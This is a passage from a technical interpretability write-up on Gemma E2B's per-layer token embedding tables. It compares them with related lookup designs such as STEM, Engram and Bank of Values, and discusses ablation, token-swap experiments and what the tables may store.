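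The saving is large for a model of this size. The complete model has 744 million parameters, including 271 million in the text part. A table with 512 numbers for each of 262,144 tokens at 24 layers would hold 3.2 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the rest of the model.

Schechter Vera and colleagues tested the choice by training versions with and without a table and comparing them on MMEB-v2, a benchmark of 78 tasks such as finding the right picture, video clip or scanned page for a query. For images and video, the score is the percentage of queries for which the model ranks the correct item first. For visual documents, the score gives more credit for relevant items nearer the top of the first five.

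| | Overall | Images | Video | Visual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the table | 55.46 | 54.67 | 47.82 | 62.37 |
| With the table | 55.07 | 54.57 | 47.13 | 61.76 |
| Difference | +0.39 | +0.10 | +0.69 | +0.61 |

They also report similar gains on text alone, where a table of tokens should help most, but give no figures. Both versions used an intermediate training recipe, so their scores are lower than the released model's 59.0.

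The differences are small. In another experiment in the same paper, continuing an earlier training stage for longer raised the video score by 0.60 and lowered the image score by 0.36, while the overall score rose by only 0.01. The 0.69 gain on video could therefore be partly ordinary variation between training runs, and the comparison has only one score for each version. Training the vision encoder instead of freezing it made a much bigger difference, about four points overall.

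The result is still good evidence that this embedding model doesn't need the table. Leaving it out would be sensible even if the scores were equal, because the table would take up so much memory. The claim that removing it improves the representations is less well supported, particularly because it's unclear from the description of the experiment whether the version with a table kept rows already trained in Gemma 4 or learned new ones.

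It is hard to draw a conclusion about E2B from this. EmbeddingGemma 2 averages its output over all positions into one vector that represents the input's overall meaning. E2B predicts an exact next token, so it may matter more that a layer can retrieve something specific to the current token. EmbeddingGemma 2 also lets every position attend to later ones, which gives it more context for interpreting each token. The argument that a table gives no direct signal for images is also weaker for E2B, because E2B generates only text, and each token it generates has its own 35 rows however many images are in the prompt. A fair test would train two text generators, one with the table and one without.

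### Reading hidden states at image positions

A per-layer vector shows what a layer receives at an image position. To find out what the model has computed about the image by that layer, a researcher has to read the hidden state. The logit lens works poorly for this because a hidden state in the middle of an image may have little to do with predicting the next word.

In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compare hidden states at image positions with hidden states of words in sentences. They ran 2.99 million image captions through each language model and stored the words' hidden states at eight layers, keeping at most 20 for each vocabulary entry. For a given image position, their method finds the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity and returns the words and sentences they came from. For instance, a patch showing a church tower matched "clocks" in a caption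 about a tower with gold clocks.

The researchers tested 15 models. Nine combined one of three language models with one of three vision encoders, and the researchers trained only the small network connecting the two. The other six were existing models such as Molmo and LLaVA. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the marked region, either directly, as a related idea, or as something elsewhere in the picture. Across 1,020 cases, its agreement with human judgements was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

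| Method | What it compares the hidden state with | Positions judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | Words in captions, at several layers | 68% |
| EmbeddingLens | The input embedding table | 32% |
| Logit lens | The output layer | 24% |

These are averages over all models and layers. LatentLens did best on Molmo-7B-D, at 86%, but reached only 33 to 35% on two larger models. The criterion is generous, since one suitable word out of five is enough and that word can refer to another part of the picture. Words such as "sky" and "wall" would suit many photographs by chance. Also giving the judge words retrieved for a different picture would show how often such matches pass.

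In E2B, the early layers are the ones that matter at image positions. LatentLens would suit E2B in that respect, because it gave consistently high scores from the first layer in the nine trained combinations. The logit lens stayed below 25% in early layers and worked well mainly in late ones, where it reached 60 to 80% for some models.

Krojer and colleagues also found that soft tokens entering the first layer often resemble words at layers 8 to 16 more than words at the first layer. The encoder's output seems to be closer to a word the model has already interpreted in context than to a raw vocabulary entry. If that holds for Gemma, E2B's projection matrices have to work with both uninterpreted tokens from text and partly interpreted ones from pictures.

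None of the 15 models has per-layer embeddings, and there seems to be no published test on Gemma 3n or Gemma 4. In E2B, the stored text vectors would contain updates from each word's own table rows, while the hidden states at image positions would contain updates from row 0. This could lower the similarity between a picture of a car and the word "car" for reasons unrelated to meaning. Subtracting the average image vector from the image positions and the average text vector from the words would remove the constant part of this difference. The full collection of text vectors is about 26 GB per model, but in a smaller comparison, using 1% of it only reduced the share of positions judged interpretable from 72% to 67%.

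A researcher can run a similar search inside the per-layer path by computing the projection component at layer 20 for all 262,144 tokens and finding those closest to an image patch's projection component. This would show which tokens the patch resembles in that part of layer 20's input. The low score for EmbeddingLens, which also uses vocabulary entries without context, suggests that many of the resulting lists would be hard to interpret.

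Krojer and colleagues point out that they did not study whether these interpretations affect what a model writes. A patch may resemble "clocks" even if the model never uses that information. Testing this would require changing the hidden state and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Lenses for sound

For audio, *Audiolens runtime lenses* contains Jacobian lenses made for E2B itself. They translate a hidden state into tokens using its average effect on the final layer.

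The recommended lens comes from 2,000 prompts, each containing a recording, an instruction and a reply. Half the recordings are speech from the LibriSpeech audiobook collection, and half are other sounds, such as barking dogs and traffic, from the FSD50K collection. The lens measures how hidden states at the audio positions, after layers 0 to 13, affect layer 34 at the point where the reply begins. A check confirmed that the text of the reply had exactly zero influence on that point, as should always be true in a causal model. This rules out a coding error that would leak the answer, but it doesn't show that the lens gives the right words.

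Moodmic uses this lens by default and reads it at layer 13. Updates at an audio position after that layer cannot affect the reply, so the lens can leave out the later table rows without missing anything relevant at that position.

An older lens was fitted only on speech, using 1,000 clips of two to four seconds, each from a different speaker. The transcripts were not used in fitting. The lens covers layers 0 to 33.

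The project also tested E2B on sounds other than speech, but the result was inconclusive because the model could not recognise them. If the lens gives "music" for a barking dog, the error could come from either the lens or E2B. The documentation therefore does not claim that the recommended lens can detect moods or recognise sound events in general.

The model may have used the sound even if the list at layer 13 is blank or irrelevant. A word such as "dog" might be readable at layer 6 and gone by layer 13, but the reply can also draw on keys and values that the audio positions produced in earlier layers.

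## Ablating and swapping per-layer vectors

A recording can show that layer 10 added a large update for "Spain", but not whether the model's answer depended on it. To test that, a researcher has to change something in the per-layer path and run the model again. Ablation removes or replaces a component to measure what the model loses. A token swap inserts the vector of a different token, such as "Germany", to see whether the output moves towards that token.

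### Four kinds of replacement

| Method | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Does the trained model need this input at all? |
| Mean ablation | An average over many tokens | Does it need what is specific to this token? |
| Resampled ablation | The vector of a random token | How much harm does a realistic but wrong vector do? |
| Token swap | The vector of a chosen token | Does the vector push the output towards that token? |

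A researcher can apply these methods to the table row, the full per-layer vector or the finished update. In Gemma, the last RMSNorm restores the update's length, so weakening the path gradually requires scaling the finished update.

Setting only the table row to zero doesn't shorten the update. In the earlier example with the table row (3, 1), the projection component (−1, 1) and the gate (1, 0.5), the update was (1.265, 0.632). Without the row it becomes (−1.265, 0.632), which has the same length but the opposite sign in its first coordinate. A loss of accuracy could come from the missing row or from the projection component, which now determines the whole update.

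Removing an update also produces hidden states that never occurred in training, because every layer added an update of roughly the same length. Later layers may fail simply because their input is unlike what they were trained on. Mean ablation usually disrupts the model less, but an average update can be atypical too. In the toy example with the two banks, each update had a length of about 1.41, while their average, (0.67, 0.59), has a length of only 0.89. If the table's rows point in unrelated directions, their mean is close to zero, so mean ablation of a row is almost the same as zero ablation.

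A more informative ablation replaces each update with the average update for the same token at the same layer. For the token "bank", for example, this keeps what the layer adds in general and removes only the influence of context.

Resampled ablation supplies vectors of a normal size, but they belong to a different token. For example, the hidden state may start from the main embedding of "Spain" while the per-layer path supplies the row for "lamp", a combination that never occurred in training. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the right information with the harm done by the wrong information. Drawing replacement tokens of similar frequency at least avoids replacing a common word's row with an untrained one.

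All these tests can understate a row's importance, because the main embedding still identifies the token after the row is gone. If accuracy barely falls, the model can manage without the row, but the row may still contain useful information.

A large drop in score, on the other hand, can exaggerate the table's value. One of the models in *STAPLE*, OLMo-2 1B with tables added to 12 of its 16 layers, averaged 45.59 on ten benchmarks after further training. Removing all 12 tables without retraining lowered the average to 32.17, a drop of 13.4 points. But a version trained on the same amount of text without tables scored 44.39, so adding them had raised the average by only 1.2 points. The drop was much larger than the gain because the other weights had adapted to the tables.

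The losses also varied by task. Scores fell by 31.08 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 7.08 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A maths solution runs to many tokens, and one bad token can ruin it, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one correct choice. The larger drop on GSM8K therefore doesn't mean that the tables mostly hold mathematics.

### Published tests of Gemma

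Nobody seems to have published a zero, mean or resampled ablation of the table in Gemma 3n or Gemma 4. DeepSeek's researchers have switched off the lookup in a trained Engram model, but Engram looks up runs of tokens rather than single tokens. The closest evidence is the EmbeddingGemma 2 comparison by Schechter Vera and colleagues, but they trained the two versions separately, so it shows only that a model can learn to do without a table. E2B was trained with one and could still perform much worse if it were removed.

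In an informal test on E4B, TheDrainFlorist's *gemma-4-e4b-it-VQ-PLE* replaced the table in an 8-bit version of the model with a compressed one that approximates the original numbers with entries from a shared codebook. The relative error was about 3% across all 262,144 rows. The model's next-token predictions were slightly closer to those of the 16-bit original than with the 8-bit table, so E4B can tolerate small errors in every row. Corrupting the codebook garbled the generated text. This confirms that the model uses the table, but badly distorted vectors might garble the text whatever the rows contain.

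*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports a true ablation on E2B, but of feed-forward activations rather than per-layer vectors. The experiment covered 18 kinds of translation, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each, and measured how consistently translation shifted the hidden states in one direction. In the final layer, replacing the feed-forward activation raised average consistency from 0.207 to 0.242. The per-layer path stayed in place, so the result doesn't show what the per-layer embedding table contributes. Because an ablation can increase a measure, researchers should check for increases as well as decreases.

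### STEM, a table inside the feed-forward block

The best-known swap of token-specific vectors comes from a different design. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, put the table inside the feed-forward block. In many recent models this block has three matrices. The up-projection and the gate projection each expand the hidden state to a much larger width, the block multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate, and the down-projection returns the product to the model's width. STEM replaces the up-projection with a table lookup. For token $t$ and block input $x$, the output is

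$$y = W^{d}\,\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W^{g}x) \odot U_t\big)$$

where $W^g$ and $W^d$ are the gate and down-projections, $U_t$ is the token's row for that layer, and SiLU is a function much like GELU. The sequence resembles Gemma's per-layer path.

The researchers trained models from scratch in two sizes, based on the designs of MobileLLM-350M and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained the smaller models on 100 billion tokens and the larger ones on a trillion, all from OLMo-Mix-1124, a public text dataset. The scores below are averages over eight tests of common sense and basic science.

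| Model | Total parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 350M, ordinary | 0.37B | 49.72 |
| 350M, table in a third of the layers | 1.14B | 50.90 |
| 350M, table in half of the layers | 1.85B | 54.20 |
| 350M, table in every layer but the first | 3.25B | 53.43 |
| 350M, table in place of the gate in a third of the layers | 1.14B | 49.10 |
| 350M, table added and up-projection kept, in a third of the layers | 1.21B | 50.60 |
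| 1B, ordinary | 1.50B | 55.82 |
| 1B, table in a third of the layers | 6.75B | 56.63 |

Replacing the gate with one looked up by token made the model slightly worse than the ordinary model. The original gate uses context to weight the row's coordinates, which a gate looked up by token can't do. Gemma also computes its gate from the hidden state, so the result supports that part of its design.

Most of the 0.81-point average gain at 1B comes from one test. The score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose by 6.06 points, which accounts for 0.76 points of the average gain. Scores fell on two of the other seven tests, and at 350M the OpenBookQA score fell by 1.80 points when a third of the layers had tables. The paper gives one score per version, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain much of this. After training on another 100 billion tokens with more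 maths and code, the 1B model with tables still scored higher than the one without, by 58.49 to 57.50.

Sadhukhan and colleagues also measured the angles between rows. Most pairs had a cosine similarity near 0, whereas the outputs of an ordinary up-projection were more alike. They suggest that this wider angular spread reduces interference between tokens and leaves more room for knowledge. However, the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.2 1B are 8,192 numbers wide, and two random vectors of that length also typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. A row that training had hardly changed could therefore look just as well separated. Rows in Gemma's table have 256 numbers, and random vectors of that length typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero, so comparing the raw spread of the two tables would be misleading.

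### Replacing Spain with Germany

For the swap, the researchers gave the 1B model the prompt "The capital of Spain is" and, without changing the text, replaced the row for "Spain" with the row for "Germany" at every layer that had a table. The most likely next word changed from "Madrid" to "Berlin", and the top four probabilities came close to those for a prompt that mentioned Germany. In longer outputs, the model wrote a paragraph about Berlin.

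Names often have different numbers of tokens, so Sadhukhan and colleagues tried four ways of matching them. In the table below, A, B, C and D are the rows of the new name's tokens.

| Scheme | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Fill the spare positions with a padding token's row P, usually on the left | Five positions, two new tokens: P P P A B |
| Copying | Repeat the new tokens, and repeat the last one again if needed | Five positions, two new tokens: A A B B B |
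| Subset selection | Keep only the tokens that seem most meaningful | Two positions, four new tokens: A D |
| Averaging | Put the mean of the new rows, M, at every position | Any lengths: M M M M M |

Swapping in the per-layer vectors for "Czech Republic", with padding or copying, made a prompt about the United States of America produce a description of Prague. With subset selection, swapping in "United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland" produced London. Replacing "United States" with "California" produced Sacramento.

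The paper describes such edits as having "high reliability and low collateral change", but supports this only with examples. It doesn't report how often the edits succeeded or failed, or measure their effect on unrelated answers. A reader can't tell whether the swap works for most countries or only for a few well-known ones.

The examples show that a row can outweigh the main embedding, since the answer changed to "Berlin" even though the residual stream still started from "Spain" and two thirds of the feed-forward blocks were unchanged. They don't show that Germany's row contains the fact that Berlin is its capital. The row might only identify the country, with attention and later feed-forward blocks supplying the capital, and swapping the whole row would give "Berlin" in both cases. A smaller edit that changed the capital but left the country's language and currency alone would be evidence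 that the row stores the fact.

### Why Gemma may respond less

Follow-up experiments in *STAPLE* are closer to Gemma because their design keeps the up-projection and adds the token's row to its output. Researchers asked a model for the largest of five numbers but swapped the row for "maximum" with the row for "minimum". The model gave the smallest number a probability of 0.93 when the prompt had no worked examples, but gave the largest number 0.97 when it had four.

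A similar swap affected code for finding the largest number in a list. The probability of a "less than" comparison, which would find the smallest, was 0.40 with no examples and 0.11 with four. Writing "minimum" in the prompt made "less than" the most likely choice regardless of the number of examples. A row swap was therefore weaker than changing the word, and the context could override it.

In another test, the researchers replaced the row for 60 with the row for 120. On a maths problem about a program with 60 downloads in its first month, the model's answer changed from 366 to 732, the correct answer if the first month had 120 downloads. The replacement applied to every 60, including any the model wrote. The researchers caution that one example doesn't show that such edits work reliably.

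Gemma's rows probably have less influence than those in either design. In a layer with a STEM table, the table is the only source of the vector that the gate multiplies, so a swap affects everything the feed-forward block produces. Gemma's feed-forward block is intact and still receives a hidden state that began as "Spain". Gemma's rows are also much smaller. Sadhukhan and colleagues point out that Gemma 3n E4B has feed-forward blocks 16,384 numbers wide but only 256 numbers per layer for each token. The projection component also still comes from "Spain" unless the researcher replaces it too. But Gemma has a row at every layer, so many small effects could add up.

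### A controlled swap for E2B

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for Gemma's table, but an experiment on hidden states is a good template. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) edited the hidden state at a country's name in Gemma 3 4B, using directions from the Jacobian lens to replace one country with another. At layer 20 of 34, the edit produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs, while a random edit of the same size never did. As an upper bound, copying the whole hidden state from a prompt about the new country worked for 99%.

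For E2B, the test items could be countries whose names are single tokens when preceded by a space and whose capitals start with different tokens. The researcher would keep only the countries whose capitals the unmodified model gets right. Forty countries would give 1,560 ordered pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because each country appears in many of them, so confidence intervals should come from resampling countries.

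Two kinds of prompt are useful. In "The capital of Spain is", the country comes before the last position, so its rows can affect the answer only at layers 0–13. In a list such as "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Spain", the country comes last, so all 35 of its rows can affect the answer. The swap can cover layers 0–4, 5–9, 10–13 and 14–34 separately, then all together. Swapping layers 14–34 in the first prompt checks the code, because it must not change the answer.

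This hook replaces the table row at one position:

```python
lm = model.model.language_model

def swap_rows(pos, new_id, layers):
    def hook(module, args, out):
        ids = torch.tensor([[new_id]], device=out.device)
        new = module.forward(ids).view(35, 256)   # already times 16
        out = out.clone()
        out.view(1, -1, 35, 256)[0, pos, layers] = new[layers]
        return out
    return hook

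handle = lm.embed_tokens_per_layer.register_forward_hook(
    swap_rows(pos, germany_id, list(range(14))))
with torch.no_grad():
    scores = model(**inputs).logits[0, -1]
handle.remove()
```

A permanent edit would instead overwrite part of the stored table, which the model card *Gemma 4 E2B-it WebGPU W4* lists as `model.language_model.embed_tokens_per_layer.weight`. That would affect every occurrence of "Spain", including those in text the model writes, so the hook gives a cleaner test.

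A success rate alone could miss a weak effect. A more sensitive measure is the score of "Berlin" minus the score of "Madrid", called $m$ here, before Gemma's cap on scores. The effect of the swap is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{swap}} - m_{\text{Spain}}}{m_{\text{Germany}} - m_{\text{Spain}}}$$

where $m_{\text{Spain}}$ and $m_{\text{Germany}}$ come from unmodified runs on the two texts. $R$ is 0 if the swap has no effect and 1 if it works as well as changing the word. Suppose the difference is −8 for Spain, 7 for Germany and −5 after the swap. The model still answers "Madrid", but $R$ is 0.2, so the row accounts for a fifth of the shift.

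Three inputs tell E2B which country it has, and the researcher can change each one separately:

| Table row | Projection component | Start of the residual stream | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Spain | Spain | The table alone |
| Spain | Germany | Spain | The projection alone |
| Germany | Germany | Spain | The whole per-layer path |
| Spain | Spain | Germany | The main embedding against the per-layer path |
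| Germany | Germany | Germany | The code: $R$ must be 1 |

The easiest way to do the fourth run is to put "Germany" in the text and use hooks to restore Spain's table rows and projection components. The effects may not be additive, because the gates and norms depend on all three inputs together.

The most important control swaps in the row of a third country, such as Italy. If Italy's row raises "Berlin" relative to "Madrid" as much as Germany's does, the swap has only weakened "Madrid". Rows from random tokens of similar frequency and length show how much disruption any wrong row causes. Replacing the row at "of" instead of the one at "Spain" tests whether the position matters. Repeating the original swap with questions about language and currency shows whether the row changes the country as a whole or just its capital.

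### From a successful edit to a stored fact

Even if swapping in Germany's row changes the output from "Madrid" to "Berlin", the table may not store capitals. Research on editing facts suggests that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact was stored.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the results of causal tracing with the success of editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT, which change a model's feed-forward weights to rewrite facts. Causal tracing adds noise to a subject's embeddings until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores one hidden state at a time to see which ones recover it. How well an edit worked was essentially unrelated to where tracing located the fact, and edits to early and middle layers often succeeded even when tracing located it elsewhere. The result held for several models, datasets and editing methods.

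For example, if a block at layer 8 stores a fact and adds 3 to the score of "Madrid", an edit at layer 5 that adds 10 to the score of "Berlin" will change the answer, even though the fact is still stored at layer 8 and was never stored at layer 5.

A token swap is somewhat better evidence than a ROME edit because it inserts a row that training produced for Germany, whereas ROME computes a change designed to produce the wanted answer. If the swap works, the row must carry usable information that distinguishes Germany from Spain, though that information may be only the country's identity.

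A single hidden state can contain several steps of the same answer. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They then replaced one US state with another in the hidden state at the city's name, such as "Texas" with "California" at "Dallas". The model gave the new capital for 92% of the tested pairs of US states, but replacing the city instead worked for only 65%. By then, the model mostly relied on the US state it had already computed. "Texas" was also readable at the last position from layer 23, but swapping it there almost never produced the new capital. A similar sequence in E2B could start with a table row that encodes little more than "Dallas".

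*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes a case where a successful edit does show where facts are stored. Researchers built feed-forward blocks to hold known facts about which author wrote which book and put them into a small model. When they swapped in a block with up to 10% of the facts changed, the edit score stayed above 0.98, while the best ordinary editing method dropped to 0.847. The researchers knew where the facts were because they had put them there, but nobody has that knowledge about Gemma's table.

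Another test is to split a word into unusual tokens. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) covers six techniques for editing or removing knowledge in five models. Splitting the same text into different tokens often brought back the old answer, whichever technique had changed it. This is especially easy to try with Gemma's table, because splitting "Spain" into smaller pieces fetches none of the rows for the usual token. If the unmodified E2B still answers "Madrid", the fact can't exist only in those rows. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, since the unusual split alone might cause it. Running the same prompts on Gemma 3, which has no per-layer table, would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the split.

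## What the lookup contributes to a model

There are three main explanations of what a model gains from looking up its tokens again after the first layer. They predict different results, but nearly all the relevant experiments used designs other than Gemma's.

The first account is that the rows store facts about tokens. The rows for "Madrid" might record that it is a city and the capital of Spain. If so, switching off the lookup should reduce accuracy far more on factual recall than on tasks where the prompt contains the answer.

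The second explanation is that the lookup restores the token's identity. As attention mixes in information from other words, a hidden state may describe the sentence but no longer identify the exact token at that position. A fresh vector for the year 1847 would let a late layer distinguish it from 1851. If so, the lookup should help most in late layers, and any vector that identifies the token should work, even one computed from the main embedding.

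The third explanation is that the lookup spares early layers some computation. If layer 2 can look up that "Madrid" is a city, the model doesn't have to compute it. If so, the lookup should help most near the bottom of the network, early hidden states should resemble those of deeper layers in an ordinary model, and reasoning should improve as well as recall.

All three accounts could be true of the same table. The layer-2 row for "Madrid" might supply the feature "city", while the layer-30 row might mainly distinguish Madrid from Barcelona. The first and third accounts overlap the most, because storing a fact also saves the model from computing it.

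### Facts and phrases in Engram

The most detailed evidence comes from Engram, DeepSeek's lookup module, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Engram looks up short phrases, or n-grams, instead of single tokens. At each position it takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. There are too many possible phrases for each to have its own row, so eight hash functions (fixed formulas that turn a phrase into a row number) choose eight rows for each of the two phrases. Different phrases sometimes share a row but are unlikely to share all eight.

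The module joins the 16 rows into one vector $e$ and computes a gate from the hidden state $h$, which has $d$ numbers:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Engram then adds $\alpha W_V e$ to the residual stream, along with a small correction from nearby positions. $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. Engram's gate $\alpha$ is a single number between 0 and 1 for each of the model's four parallel residual streams, so it can scale down the whole lookup, which Gemma's gate can't do.

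The Engram paper compares two mixture-of-experts models trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Both have 26.7 billion parameters and use 3.8 billion of them per token. One has 72 experts to choose from in each layer. The other has 55 and uses the 5.7 billion parameters this frees for Engram tables at layers 2 and 15 of 30.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
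| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| C3 (reading, in Chinese) | 60.1 | 63.6 | +3.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |

Scores improved least on the first two of these six tests, where they should have improved most if the tables were mainly a store of facts. The comparison slightly understates the tables' role in storing facts, because the experts that Engram replaced would also have stored some.

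With the lookup switched off, the trained model kept only 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests (29% on TriviaQA), but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension (93% on C3). Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram is the "primary repository for parametric knowledge".

That conclusion is too strong. With the lookup switched off, the model keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score of 50.7, or about 15, whereas the model trained without Engram scored 48.8. Most of the drop therefore occurs because this model learned to depend on its tables, as with the STAPLE ablation. The researchers warn that the model never trained with the lookup switched off. The percentages are also hard to compare, because C3 is a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns a fair score, while TriviaQA requires the exact answer.

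The third account predicts the same drop. Without the lookup, the model may fail to recognise "Alexander the Great" as one person, and so fail to retrieve facts about him stored in later layers. In a reading test, the passage supplies those facts.

Engram's gate plots fit this explanation. The gate opens at the last token of names such as "the Milky Way" and set phrases such as "By the way", and it does the same in Chinese. "By the way" has no facts to recall, so the lookup seems to respond to familiar phrases in general. But each token has eight gate values, not all of them interpretable, and the researchers plotted the ones that best matched this pattern.

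### Sparing the early layers

Recognising a phrase can take an ordinary model several layers. In a Patchscopes example that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, the hidden state at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented the country at layers 1 to 3 and a royal title at layers 4 and 5, and did not identify Diana until layer 6. A phrase table could supply some of this information at layer 2.

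The Engram paper applied the logit lens to every layer and measured how far each layer's predictions were from the model's final ones. Predictions approached their final values in earlier layers in Engram models than in models without Engram, and the difference was largest in the early layers.

They also used CKA to compare hidden states at the last token of named entities. For each Engram layer, they found the five most similar layers in the ordinary model and averaged their layer numbers, weighted by similarity. Layer 5 with Engram corresponded to about layer 12 without it. This average is biased upwards for the lowest layers (the five layers nearest to layer 1 are layers 1 to 5, which average 3), but the bias can't explain a shift from 5 to 12. A phrase lookup should help most with named entities, so the shift may be smaller for other text.

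A third test placed the lookup at different layers. In a 12-layer model with a validation loss of 1.808, adding a 1.6-billion-parameter Engram module at layer 2 reduced the loss to 1.770. Placing it at layer 1 was worse, probably because the gate there has little context, and the benefit shrank as the module moved deeper than layer 2. Splitting the same number of parameters between layers 2 and 6 gave a loss of 1.768. These results fit the third of the three accounts best.

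In *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models*, Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe SCONE, an earlier method from Google. They trained a second transformer alongside the main one to compute input embeddings for frequent phrases of two to five tokens. After training, they stored its output for each phrase in a table, so the main model can look up these precomputed embeddings without running the second transformer.

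The results below are perplexities averaged over 11 collections of text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. All the models were trained on 200 billion tokens.

| Main model | Stored phrases | Second transformer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | None | 16.08 |
| 1B | 10 million | 0.6B | 15.46 |
| 1B | 10 million | 1.8B | 15.13 |
| 1B | 1 billion | 0.6B | 15.19 |
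| 1B | 1 billion | 1.8B | 14.58 |
| 1.9B | None | None | 14.60 |

With the largest table, the 1B model matched an ordinary 1.9B model while doing about half the arithmetic when generating text. Starting from the smallest version, tripling the size of the second transformer lowered perplexity by 0.33, and storing a hundred times as many phrases lowered it by 0.27. The quality of the precomputed vectors therefore mattered at least as much as their number.

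The saving applies only once the model is in use. Training takes more computation because of the second transformer, and a billion phrases take up about 7.7 terabytes on solid-state disks. In a smaller experiment, a model with 1,439 million parameters during training, most of them in the second transformer, reached a perplexity of 22.1, compared with 21.9 for an ordinary model with 1,099 million.

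Gemma's table has no rows for phrases, so it can save less work of this kind. It can replace only the early-layer computation that depends on the token alone, such as identifying its language or part of speech.

### Has the model lost track of the token?

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues at Apple argue for the second account in *TIDE* (2026). They ran an ordinary 1B model on sentences that differed in a single token, such as "their" and "there", "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", or 1847 and 1851. The hidden states at that token stayed close together through most of the layers.

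A feed-forward block may struggle to separate such states again. Suppose two hidden states are a distance $\delta$ apart and the block can stretch distances by at most a factor of $L$. If the correct outputs are $C$ apart, the block's error on at least one of the two tokens must be at least

$$\frac{C - L\delta}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, $L = 5$ and $C = 2$, the error is at least 0.75. A table has no such limit, because the rows for two tokens can be as different as training makes them.

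TIDE adds several token tables that all layers share. Each layer adds a mixture of their rows, or nothing, to the hidden state. With the tables, hidden states for similar tokens were further apart, especially from the middle layers on. This is weak evidence of what the tables contribute, since adding different vectors to two states will usually separate them. It also doesn't show that the ordinary model had lost the distinction between those tokens, because a model can still use a small difference.

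The evidence in *LLMs Explain't* (2026) has a similar problem. The paper reports that by the middle layers, a token's hidden state has much less cosine similarity to its original embedding. But if a layer rotated every vector by 90 degrees, the similarity could fall to zero with no loss of information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims in its title that models are injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different internal vectors. The token's identity may therefore still be present but hard for later layers to use.

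In TIDE, using eight tables lowered the loss by 0.704 on the rarest tenth of tokens and by only 0.068 on the most common. In the last layer, the model gave the "add nothing" option 53% of the weight for the rarest tokens and 89% for the most common. These results fit the first account, because many rare tokens are parts of names and technical terms, and fit the second equally well if rare tokens are the easiest to lose track of. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest instead that, with several tables, each appearance of a rare token updates more parameters. The ordinary model also had fewer parameters in total, so some of the gain may come from size alone.

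### Tests in attention's value vectors

In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated token identity from stored content more directly. They computed attention's value vectors from the main input embedding instead of the hidden state, using a separate matrix for each layer, much as Gemma computes its projection component.

A 12-layer model with 135 million parameters had a loss of 0.854 bits per byte in an ordinary run. Using the main embedding in the last four layers lowered the loss to 0.845, and combining it with the hidden state gave the same result, so context added nothing measurable once these layers had the token's identity. Early layers did benefit from context, since the loss rose to 0.872 when every layer reused the first layer's context-free value vectors.

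The researchers next replaced the main embedding with a table, a design called Bank of Values. They compared the versions at 780 million parameters, using the same amount of training compute for each.

| Source of value vectors in the last third of layers | Loss | Average score on 21 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state (ordinary) | 0.722 | 0.260 |
| Main input embedding | 0.719 | 0.259 |
| A table for each layer | 0.714 | 0.272 |

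The main embedding gave less than half of the improvement in loss and none of the improvement in test scores. The second and third rows would match if only identity mattered, so the tables appear to hold something else useful. The comparison is flawed, as He and colleagues point out, because the table version needs less computation per token and so saw more text within the same budget.

Other models keep the ordinary value vector and add a looked-up one, known as a value embedding. *MoVE* (2026) stores several embeddings per token, shares them among all attention layers and gives each attention head its own mixture. *Memory Attention* (2026) combines a token's stored vector with keys computed from context, and has no separate value projection. He and colleagues compared their Bank of Values tables with a simpler version that adds value embeddings in every second layer. The losses were similar,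 but Bank of Values did better on three of four selected tests and tied on the fourth. The versions also differed in which layers they changed and how they scaled the vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the value vector rather than adding to it.

Engram works best near the bottom of the network and Bank of Values near the top, which looks like a contradiction between the third account and the second. But the two designs do different things:

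| | Engram | Bank of Values |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks up | Phrases of two or three tokens | Single tokens |
| What it does with the result | Adds it to the residual stream | Uses it instead of the ordinary value vector |
| Best position tested | Layer 2 of 12, or layers 2 and 6 together | The last third of the layers |

Bank of Values replaces value vectors, which in early layers removes context that the model still needs, while Engram adds phrase vectors and removes nothing. Gemma looks up single tokens, as Bank of Values does, but adds the result, as Engram does, so neither experiment shows which of Gemma's layers benefit most.

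### LongCat's comparison of phrases and layers

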